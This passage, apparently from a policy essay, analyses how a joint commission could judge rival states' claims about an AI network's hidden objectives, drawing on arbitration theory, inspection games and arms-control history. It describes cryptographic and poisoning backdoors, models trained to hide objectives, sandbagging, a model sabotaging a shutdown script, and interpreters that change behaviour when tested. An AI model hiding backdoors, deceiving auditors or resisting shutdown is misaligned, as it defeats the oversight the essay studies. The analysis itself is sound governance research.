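The commission could instead investigate for itself, as judges do in inquisitorial legal systems. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, assumed an arbitrator who is on average as well informed as the two parties, and still found the adversarial procedure strictly better. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof. An investigator who finds nothing doesn't learn much, but when neither party presents evidence, the arbitrator can rule against the one that should have had it. In a dispute over how a network came to be the way it is, that party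 will usually be State A.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither procedure dominates. In their model the parties have better information, but the judge works from the most favourable piece of evidence on each side, whereas a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. Suppose five tests rate a network's suspiciousness at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 out of 10. If A shows the 1 and B shows the 9, the judge takes the midpoint, 5, while the investigator's average is 3.4.

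In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) set up laboratory disputes in which one party knew a damaging fact. The inquisitorial procedure revealed the fact more often when the other party had no idea of it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue. If these results carry over, the commission should ask its own questions about records that only A holds, and leave the interpreters to argue over what both have seen.

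### Claims the judge cannot check

Much of what an interpreter says about a network's activations will be assertion, at least to a human commissioner. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study a decision-maker who consults, in turn, two biased experts who can claim anything without penalty or proof. If each expert speaks once, the decision-maker never learns the whole truth. Hearing the second expert doesn't help if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, and a longer debate with rebuttals can then reveal the whole truth.

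This is more hopeful than the cheap-talk argument from Chen and colleagues, in which a sensible judge may end up ignoring both debaters. The two are compatible because their speakers want different things. Krishna and Morgan's experts want a decision somewhat higher or lower than the facts warrant, so the facts still matter to them. An interpreter that wants an acquittal whatever the network is like has no such stake in accuracy, so the commission learns nothing from its unsupported claims. The commission might therefore learn more from talk if it asked a graded question, such as how many months of extra monitoring the network needs, because even hostile governments may prefer a sensible answer to an absurd one.

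Most real evidence is stronger than assertion but weaker than proof. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that little needs to be provable if the decision-maker knows that the speakers' preferences conflict. Intuitively, B's interpreter doesn't have to prove what the network's objectives are, as long as it can refute A's account if that account is false. But it can't do that when A's account rests on an obfuscated argument.

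### When both governments want the same false verdict

Suppose the two states have a treaty that took ten years to negotiate. A finding of non-compliance would oblige B to withdraw, and B's leader has staked an election on the treaty's success. This time the network has failed three tests out of five, and the full record puts the probability of non-compliance at 91%. Both governments want the network cleared, so each interpreter shows the commission only the same two passes. A commission that takes this evidence at face value would put the probability at 7%.

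Each interpreter is doing what its own government wants and would do the same if it had never heard of the other, so the two have not colluded. Nobody has lied either. The contest fails because the third premise is false: neither side prefers the right verdict to the wrong one. If the interpreters were only exchanging assertions, Krishna and Morgan's result for experts who lean the same way would apply, and the second interpreter would add nothing.

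Milgrom and Roberts mention that competition can also help an unsophisticated judge who is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. This does not help here, because the parties are two governments that want an acquittal, and a commission devoted to their welfare would give them one. The people who would suffer if the network turned out to be dangerous have no interpreter at the hearing.

A sceptical commission could still infer that the three missing results are failures if it knows that there were five tests and that both governments want to save the treaty. But the governments appoint the commissioners, and a government that would rather not know is unlikely to say so. The outward signs may be slight, such as B's interpreter requesting few tests or dropping an objection after one exchange.

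The obvious protection is to let an outsider, such as a third state or an independent laboratory, bring evidence. A single outsider who has the three failures as evidence and wants the right verdict would restore the missing premise. The outsider would also need access to the network, which the two governments might be reluctant to grant.

Both states could also want the network condemned. A's civilian leaders might want an excuse to shut down a network that their own military built, and B would be unlikely to object. Both interpreters could then argue for condemning a network that complies.

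### Hired experts and the side that pays them

The economists' partisans knowingly favor one side, but human experts often do so without realizing it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes adversarial allegiance as a bias that comes from working for one side and affects an expert's thoughts and feelings as well as their conduct. This bias can affect even an expert who is trying to be fair. Experts can also slant testimony on purpose, which breaches professional ethics.

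*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 108 paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed the same offenders from case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used measures of risk, and those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which, if scores follow a bell curve, puts the average prosecution expert's score above about 80% of the defence experts' scores.

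Lawyers also look for experts who already lean their way, so disagreement in a real trial might come entirely from selection. The experiment ruled this out by assigning the experts at random. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, add that in follow-up surveys the experts knew about allegiance in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own.

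A state could produce both effects in an AI. B can train many interpreters and select the one most suspicious of A's networks. It can also train that interpreter further on material in which A always turns out to be cheating. The interpreter may then sincerely believe what B wants it to say, in which case a search for signs of lying would find none.

The commission can run an experiment on an AI interpreter that would be impossible with a human psychologist. It can give identical copies of B's interpreter the same network, telling some copies that it is A's and others that it is B's, and compare their reports. If it uses deliberately misaligned networks in some trials, it can also measure how often the interpreter is right. A capable interpreter might notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour, so finding no bias would be weaker evidence than finding bias.

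Robertson and Yokum, in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, study a courtroom remedy in which an intermediary chooses and pays an expert who doesn't know which side asked for the opinion. B's interpreter almost certainly knows that B trained it, but the commission might still be able to hide whose network the interpreter is examining, at least in the trials.

### How judges cope with opposed experts

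Opposing experts' biases might cancel out if the judge handled them well, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Boudreau and McCubbins's *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008) found that competing experts told the truth often enough for the people playing jurors to improve their decisions, although game theory predicted otherwise. Their *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009) compared sophisticated and unsophisticated subjects on easy and difficult problems, and found that competing testimony on its own did not bring the unsophisticated subjects up to the level of the others. Nearly all commissioners hearing an argument about activations would be unsophisticated in this sense.

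Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence* reports that opposing experts identify flaws in bad research when lawyers ask them to testify against it. But Levett and Kovera (2008) found that hearing an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, without making them better at telling good methods from bad. Cross-examination didn't seem to help them spot flaws either.

That sort of scepticism favours State A, even though it looks fair. If the commission discounts both interpreters completely, it stays at 20% whatever they have found, and it clears State A's network. A's interpreter can therefore succeed without winning the argument, just by making the whole subject look like a quarrel between hired experts.

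### What AI debaters do

Language models already differ according to where they come from. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) compared the moral judgements in popular models' descriptions of controversial political figures. Western and non-Western models differed in their judgements of prominent actors in geopolitical conflicts. The same model also gave consistently different judgements in Chinese and in English. Judging politicians is very different from identifying a network's objectives, but these results show that a model can acquire a national slant even when nobody has assigned it to argue for a state.

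A slant like this could make an interpreter more convincing. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what four models believed about 300 moral and other contested questions. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave stable answers. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, and all four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

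Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That only partly helps the commission. An interpreter that knows the network is compliant may argue less well that it isn't, but one that B has trained to believe the charge would not have this disadvantage. The experiment also used questions with no correct answers, so it could not show whether the judge ended up closer to the truth.

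Other results complicate the design of a hearing. When a separate model compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so these qualities don't show that a debater believes its argument. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more often than chance in all but one of the pairings. If B's interpreter reports first, as Beniers and colleagues' reasoning suggests, A's interpreter gets that advantage. When the models could choose a side and learned that the judge disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's view.

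The judge in those debates chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, so its own opinions probably had a strong influence on its verdicts. National commissioners will have strong opinions too. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested human judges with firm views on a subject that does have right answers. Their 68 participants, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical, assessed factual claims about the disease. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong one half the time.

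Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single advisor it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single advisor did the most harm when it argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one. Only 49.3% of those judgements were still right at the end. So a commission that has to listen to one partisan is probably better off listening to two. Debate beat the single advisor by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges, but its 4.7-point advantage among sceptical judges was not statistically significant.

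GPT-4o is also a weak advocate by the standards of late 2026. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Two interpreters that skilled might balance each other. But a commissioner who finds both compelling still has to decide, and a test that the commission can rerun is a better basis for that decision than a speech.

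The commission could also use AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas that imitated people with different beliefs, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, well above the human judges. But the two governments would have to agree on whose AI does the judging.

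## False accusations of misalignment

If State B wants a hearing where it can slant the evidence, it can trigger one by accusing State A's network of having objectives that A never declared. A charge that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily a false accusation.

Suppose B's interpreter runs a probe over 10,000 of the network's conversations, and the probe flags ten as plotting against humans. If B concludes in good faith, but wrongly, that the network is plotting, it has raised an honest false alarm. If B thinks there is a 40% chance of a plot but tells the commission it is nearly certain, it is exaggerating. B makes a false accusation if it brings the charge knowing that the same probe flags one conversation in a thousand on harmless networks, and so would be expected to flag ten here even if the network were innocent.

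Whether an accusation counts as "false" here depends on what the accuser knows, so one that B invents is false even if it happens to be right. A true accusation can also look like a ruse, as the American warning about DeepCent-2 did to Beijing in *AI 2027*.

### What the accuser gains

B gains most directly if the commission suspends A's network while it investigates, because B keeps those months of advantage even if the commission later rejects the accusation. An inquiry may also force A to open its weights or training records, which B's intelligence services would like to see anyway. A government that wants to leave a treaty can claim that the other side broke it first. A government that is secretly breaking the treaty can accuse its rival early, so that the rival's later accusation sounds like retaliation.

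Governments already suspect each other of using accusations as pretexts. In September 2026 US agencies accused Chinese laboratories of copying American models by distillation, or training one model to mimic another's outputs. China's commerce ministry called the accusation a pretext for industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* recounts how NATO and the G7 warned in March 2022 that Russia might use allegations about chemical or biological weapons as a pretext for using unconventional weapons itself.

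### When a false charge pays

Suppose State B gains 30 arbitrary units from a successful false accusation and loses 50 if it is exposed, through lost allies, lost credibility and penalties. If the chance of exposure is *p*, B's expected gain is 30(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 30 − 80*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 37.5%. At a 25% chance of exposure, B gains 10 on average, and at 50% it loses 10.

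A larger penalty can make up for a small chance of exposure, but it has to grow quickly as that chance falls. If the commission exposes only one false charge in ten, the loss must exceed 270, nine times the gain, for B to be better off staying quiet.

This is a small example of an inspection game, a type of model that grew out of arms control work in the 1960s. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present it as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. An ordinary test must balance false alarms against missed violations. In an inspection game, the inspected party also chooses its conduct based on how the inspector will inspect. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. In these models, the suspect is usually the inspected state. Here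 the accuser is also a suspect, so the commission has to investigate the accusation as well as the network.

The commission may not have to check every charge. If a thorough check exposes three fabrications in four, then checking slightly more than half of all charges, chosen at random, raises the chance of exposure above 37.5%. If a thorough check exposes only one in four, B will accuse even if the commission checks every charge.

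The simple model leaves out the possibility that nobody proves or disproves the charge. Suppose a false charge has a 25% chance of success, a 15% chance of exposure and a 60% chance of ending unresolved. If an unresolved charge is worth nothing to B, B breaks even. If it is worth just 5, because it delays A by a few weeks, B gains 3 on average and accuses. Much therefore depends on how often charges about a network end unresolved, and there are good reasons to expect that most would.

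### Easy to make, hard to refute

In the earlier example with five tests, a compliant network had a 10% chance of failing each one. If B's interpreter runs twenty such tests instead, a compliant network has an 88% chance of failing at least one. B can then report any failures and leave out the tests the network passed.

An accuser would find plenty of failures to cite in existing models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, tested Chinese and American models with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models still complied with 8%.

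The wording of a test can matter as much as the choice of test. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 runs out of 100. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7. Both figures are accurate, but an accuser would quote the higher one and the model's owner the lower.

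Even a confession is weak evidence of misalignment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried steering models by adding a pattern associated with honesty to their activations while they answered. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. An interpreter that wanted a false confession could probably get one this way, and the commission would hear it from the network itself.

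State A could answer any of this evidence by showing that the network is clean, but a theorem about backdoors suggests that it can't show this. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a network's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a system for approving loans. The firm could build in a backdoor that makes the system approve any application after a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the loan amount, and then charge applicants for that change.

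Their first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered network behaves like the original unless an input carries a valid signature. Someone who lacks the key and can only query the network has no practical way to find even one input on which the two differ.

For the second construction, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in two simple types of network, no efficient method can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even given the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, some closely related to modern cryptography, are hard to solve. Under those assumptions, no practical test can find every backdoor in every network. But neither of the two types is much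 like a large language model, so the result doesn't establish that A could hide a backdoor this well in its own system.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, an investigator with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the trigger too. In experiments on four language models, every backdoor of this kind that worked could be reconstructed. But the investigator must already have examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't cover detecting whether a backdoor exists. The theorem also doesn't apply if State A, which trains its own network, tampers with the random numbers or the weights directly.

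Shin's model of arbitration supported placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party. That case is weaker here because an innocent State A has no way to prove its innocence. If the commission requires such proof, every accusation will succeed. If it requires proof of guilt instead, an accusation will fail even when it is true, provided the backdoor is sufficiently well hidden.

### What honest auditors find

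An accusation would be easier to judge if honest investigators reliably found hidden objectives when they existed and nothing when they didn't. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to identify it. In the best-known example, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on a reward system with exploitable flaws, according to *Spilling the Beans* (2025). Sheshadri and colleagues add that the model learned to conceal its objective, and that three of the four human teams found it anyway. In another 2025 game, about models that deliberately underperform, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify them.

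*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so the game could run thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

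The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many document openings, which the suspect model then continued outside its usual role as an assistant. It did not need access to the network's internals, unlike some of the tools it outperformed. On the models hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22.2%.

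These rates are poor evidence of how often the investigator makes false accusations. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right, so it could name nine behaviours the model didn't have without lowering its score. All 56 models also had a behaviour to find, so the rates don't show how often the investigator would have accused a model that had none. The commission would need to know that before it could act on an accusation.

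The table applies two of the success rates to the commission's starting estimate of 20%. It treats naming the behaviour as raising an alarm. The false-alarm rates are invented.

| Chance of finding a real violation | False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.0% | 5% | 74% | 10% |
| 58.0% | 30% | 33% | 13% |
| 22.2% | 5% | 53% | 17% |

An honest alarm could be strong or weak evidence, depending on a number that nobody has measured here. In all three cases, a clean report is weak evidence that the network is aligned, and it is weakest when the network's makers have hidden the objective well.

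Better investigators should improve on these figures, since Haiku 4.5 is small and well behind the best models of late 2026. But the networks that states fight over will also be harder to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the behaviours they planted may be easier to find than objectives that emerge more diffusely during training.

### The record in arms control

The closest historical case to a false accusation before a joint commission is Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine. After invading in February 2022, Russia repeatedly alleged that the United States and Ukraine were running a military biological programme there, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has no inspectors, but a member can call a formal consultative meeting, and Russia did so that summer. According to Lentzos, the only previous such meeting was in 1997, when Cuba accused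 the United States of spreading insects to attack its crops.

Russia's case in September 2022 rested on an American patent, the collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories, American funding for those laboratories, and a Turkish drone that could spray aerosol. All of these existed, but states disputed whether they amounted to a weapons programme. According to Lentzos's reading of the documents, no state other than Russia said they did. Eight states supported Russia's use of the procedure or said that it had raised questions worth answering, 42 rejected the allegations, 12 took no side, and 25 attended without putting a view on record. The meeting ended inconclusively, as the one in 1997 had.

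Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's fifteen members. According to Arms Control Today, no state had asked for this before, and the convention does not explain how such an investigation should work. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten members abstained.

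The speeches in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) show what states outside the dispute wanted from an accuser. Mexico said that the accusing state must supply evidence before any investigation, and Ghana asked for a compelling initial case. Norway objected that Russia had drafted the resolution about its own complaint. China replied that Russia's questions had gone unanswered. Brazil and India argued that the convention needs a proper verification system.

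Nobody outside the Russian government can be sure what it believed, but Russia made a charge it could not support and kept pressing it after most of the states that took a position had rejected it. Russia failed to get a finding against its rivals, but it lost little, because the convention has no penalty for an unfounded complaint. In the earlier arithmetic, the charge counts as unresolved, and Russia could go on repeating it.

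The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections and includes safeguards against their abuse. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the accused member has no right to refuse. The executive council can stop the inspection within twelve hours, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If the council later finds that the accuser abused the right, it considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost.

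No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so the clause against abuse has never been used. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest one possible reason: states don't request these inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. The problem would be worse for a commission on AI, because the accused would itself be a great power. The commission should therefore worry about accusations that nobody dares to make as well as false ones.

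The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended after the United States and Russia accused each other of violating it. For the treaty's first thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one. Those inspections had long ended by 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile of forbidden range. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. In 2019 Russia put the disputed missile on display, but its range couldn't be determined by looking at it. The United States left the treaty that August. The two governments couldn't settle a dispute about a physical object with a measurable range, and they would have even less to measure if the accusation were that a neural network was misaligned.

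### Governments testing a rival's models

No government has yet gone before a joint body to formally accuse a rival's network of having secret objectives. But the United States regularly evaluates Chinese models, and the reaction to those evaluations gives some idea of how such an accusation would be received.

Besides the jailbreak results, CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. These claims are specific and testable, but the announcement put them next to a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates", which made it easy for anyone who disliked the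 findings to dismiss them as salesmanship.

CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that November, and in May 2026 it published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at about eight months. CAISI chose its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the tests on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

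The reaction was still sceptical. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed to an independent index on which the gap between the two countries had stayed roughly constant instead of widening. Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, which is part of the difficulty. Keeping a test secret makes it a better measure, because developers can't train their models on it, but also prevents outsiders from rerunning it. A joint commission could deal with both problems by holding the secret tests itself.

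In July 2026 CAISI brought in a second government's institute, UK AISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model fell well short of the leading American ones. The assessment's main benchmark was public, and the institutes stated that their results were preliminary and that one estimate rested on a single benchmark. Beijing would hardly accept Britain, an American ally, as neutral, but involving a second institute makes it harder to invent a result.

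A charge about a network's hidden properties is harder to rebut. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Research on backdoors makes this plausible, but a developer can't rebut it by passing ordinary evaluations, because the charge already assumes the models might pass. The report also has a classified annex, and developers can't respond to evidence they aren't allowed to read.

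China has made charges of its own. In July 2026 a Chinese vulnerability database affiliated with the industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could send users' locations and identifiers to the company. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* quotes an Anthropic engineer who confirmed that the company had launched an experiment in March to catch unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation, and said the company was about to remove it. Constantin (2026), in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*, reported the warning alongside the House committees' inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models. Both sides soon agreed that the mechanism existed, because people can read ordinary code, but they disagreed about whether to call it a backdoor or a defence against abuse.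 If the suspected backdoor had been in a neural network, they would probably still be arguing about whether it existed.

Some people are convinced, before any test is run, that the other side will cheat. Dodge and Hochberg hold that Beijing wants an AI agreement because it intends to cheat, and that an inspector would find almost nothing to check in an AI model. A commissioner who agreed might start out believing that non-compliance is 80% likely rather than 20%. State B would then need an occasion for a vote but hardly any evidence.

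### What might deter a false charge

The commission could refuse to hear any charge that doesn't come with a test it can rerun. It could also require B to register its tests in advance, as CAISI did with its benchmarks, and to say which objective it thinks A's network has. The commission could use a specific objective to predict what the network will do next, while a vague charge of misalignment fits almost any odd behaviour. The commission could also run the same test on B's own networks. If they fail just as often, the result isn't evidence of a problem particular to A's network.

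Rerunning a test filters out many chance failures. With the earlier figures, a compliant network that failed a test by chance has a 90% chance of passing a fresh version, while a non-compliant one still fails half the time. But a pass doesn't prove that B lied, since an honest accuser's charge can also fail by chance. Reproducible evidence therefore makes false charges less likely to succeed but exposes few of them, so B may keep making them unless it is penalized when they fail.

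Suppose the commission charges a fee of 50 for every failed accusation, and a successful one earns the accuser 30. If State B honestly suspects A and has a 40% chance of convincing the commission, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 50, a loss of 18. It will stay silent, and A may get away with a real violation. A fee of 10 works better. The honest accuser then expects to gain 6, while a fabricator with a 20% chance of success expects to lose 2. This fee deters anyone whose chance of success is below 25%.

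A fee deters accusations that are hard to prove, even when they are honest. An honest accuser who suspects a well-hidden backdoor would be among the first to give up. The commission could keep the heavy penalty for cases in which it can show fabrication, such as a doctored log, and charge the modest fee for other failed accusations. Both the penalty and the fee work only if a great power pays when it loses.

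Another approach is to remove the grounds for some charges in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the inspector supply the random numbers, or having several parties generate them jointly, because their strongest backdoors depend on tampering with those numbers. The trainer would also prove that it ran the agreed procedure. If both states had contributed randomness when A trained its network, B could not plausibly claim that A had rigged it. However, A would have to agree to the method before any dispute, and the proof would take much more computation than the training alone. The method also suits a standard procedure better than one that depends on the trainer's own expertise, and it would do nothing about objectives that arose because honest training went wrong.

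Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that monitors power use, chip exports and cloud computing, with inspections that begin automatically when the data look anomalous. No government would have to accuse another, so none could gain from a false accusation, and fear of making an accusation would not prevent an inspection. They also favour permanent, neutral inspectors, whose findings are harder to dismiss as political. It would be unusual for two rival states to set up such a body. In their data on 33 treaties, about 47% of the verification mechanisms in multilateral agreements use institutional inspectors, against about 5% in agreements between two states, where the parties nearly always inspect each other.

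Automatic triggers respond to computation, but a state can change a network's objectives with very little of it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some of their hidden behaviours with 6,000 training conversations, and training on so few would not show up in data from a power grid. The two states could instead schedule an inspection of every major network before its release and at fixed intervals afterwards. These inspections would not require anyone to suspect anything, although someone would still have to be willing to make an accusation if a problem arose between them.

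## Unequal stakes and unequal interpreters

Two states can want different verdicts even when neither has lied or hidden anything, because one may have more to lose from a wrong acquittal and the other from a wrong condemnation. One state may also have a much better interpreter, and the verdict may then depend on the interpreters' skill instead of the truth.

### One estimate, two verdicts

The commission can make two mistakes. A wrong acquittal clears a non-compliant network, and a wrong condemnation halts a compliant one. Let *p* be the probability that the network is non-compliant, and assume that a correct verdict costs nothing. Clearing the network then costs a state, on average, *p* times its loss from a wrong acquittal. Halting it costs (1 − *p*) times its loss from a wrong condemnation. The state should want a halt when clearing would cost it more, which happens when *p* is above this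 threshold:

*p*\* = cost of wrong condemnation / (cost of wrong condemnation + cost of wrong acquittal)

State B fears the network and gets no use from it. Suppose it rates the harm of a wrong condemnation at 10 and of a wrong acquittal at 90, so its threshold is 10%. State A would lose its most powerful system in a halt, so suppose it rates these harms at 60 and 40, which puts its threshold at 60%.

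At the commission's starting estimate of 20%, B expects to lose 18 if the commission clears the network and 8 if the commission halts it. A expects to lose 8 from clearing and 48 from halting. So B wants the network halted and A wants it cleared, even though they believe the same thing about it, and more honesty would not end the dispute.

More evidence might. Take the earlier example of five tests, with the same failure rates of 50% and 10%.

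| Tests failed | Probability of non-compliance | State A wants | State B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Clear | Clear |
| 1 | 11% | Clear | Halt |
| 2 | 52% | Clear | Halt |
| 3 or more | 91% or more | Halt | Halt |

Even if both states saw every result, they would disagree in about 41% of disputes. With ten tests, they would disagree only when the network failed exactly three, which would happen in about 7% of disputes. Unequal stakes therefore matter most when there is little evidence, as is usually the case for neural networks.

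If B would lose nothing from a false charge, or would gain from one, it wants a halt whatever the evidence, and an interpreter loyal to B will be a partisan debater. Evidence can still change the mind of a state with a threshold of 10% or 60%.

### Who has to bring the evidence

Lawyers call such a threshold a standard of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that it is also called a burden of persuasion. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* adds that a court in an adversarial system generally can't search for evidence itself, so it needs a rule about which party must present some.

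If the commission starts at 20%, the threshold determines which side must bring evidence. Under B's 10% rule, A loses unless it brings evidence at least 2.25 times as likely to come from a compliant network as from a non-compliant one. Under A's 60% rule, B loses unless it brings evidence at least six times as likely to come from a non-compliant network as from a compliant one. If neither side finds anything, the side whose threshold is used wins.

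Criminal law strongly favours the accused. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that makes a wrong conviction ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, conviction requires a probability of guilt of at least 90.9%. A network that failed three tests out of five would narrowly escape, with a probability of 90.6%. This standard would suit A, but B would be unlikely to accept it for a network that might be dangerous.

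The commission could instead add up both states' losses. They would lose 70 from a wrong condemnation and 130 from a wrong acquittal, which gives a threshold of 35%. This assumes that the two governments measure their losses in the same units and report them honestly. If B said that it would lose 300 from a wrong acquittal instead of 90, the threshold would fall to 17% and the commission would halt the network before hearing any evidence. The states would do better to fix one threshold before any dispute and apply it to both countries' networks, because B would then be subject to any standard it demanded of A.

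That negotiation would be political. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismologists. Each reflected how much uncertainty the government proposing it would accept. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

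### Remedies short of a halt

A third verdict can help. Suppose the commission could let A's network run under close monitoring. This would cost A 5 if the network is compliant and 12 if it isn't, and B 2 and 25. At a 20% probability of non-compliance, the expected costs are:

| Verdict | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | 18 |
| Monitor | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Halt | 48 | 8 |

Both states now prefer monitoring. With these made-up figures, they agree on it only while the probability is between about 15% and 24%, but outside that range less is at stake in their disagreement. At 30%, for example, B would again prefer a halt, from which it would lose 7, but it would lose only 8.9 from monitoring, compared with 27 from clearing the network.

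Daley also favours graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or a suspension of reciprocal market access. He warns that a system which detects a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information too late to serve as a warning. Monitoring has the same weakness, so it is a compromise with little downside only if the commission could still stop the network once the monitors saw something wrong.

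### What the inspected state gives away

The threshold accounts only for the harm from a mistaken verdict, but an inspection harms A even if the verdict is right. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model of bargaining between an arming state and a monitoring state to explain why this harm so often prevents agreement. Monitoring has to reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than the arming state can safely allow.

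In the model, this conflict, rather than the temptation to cheat, is the obstacle to a deal. If inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal by making inspections thorough enough, however tempting cheating was.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies expected Iraq to hide its programmes well, so they concluded that the programmes still existed despite having little direct evidence. The failure to reassure them contributed to the 2003 war. A commission that treats A's secrecy as a sign of guilt could make the same mistake.

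The model leaves out false alarms, so a complying state in the model has to worry only about spying. State A also has to worry that the commission will wrongly condemn it, which gives it another reason to refuse access.

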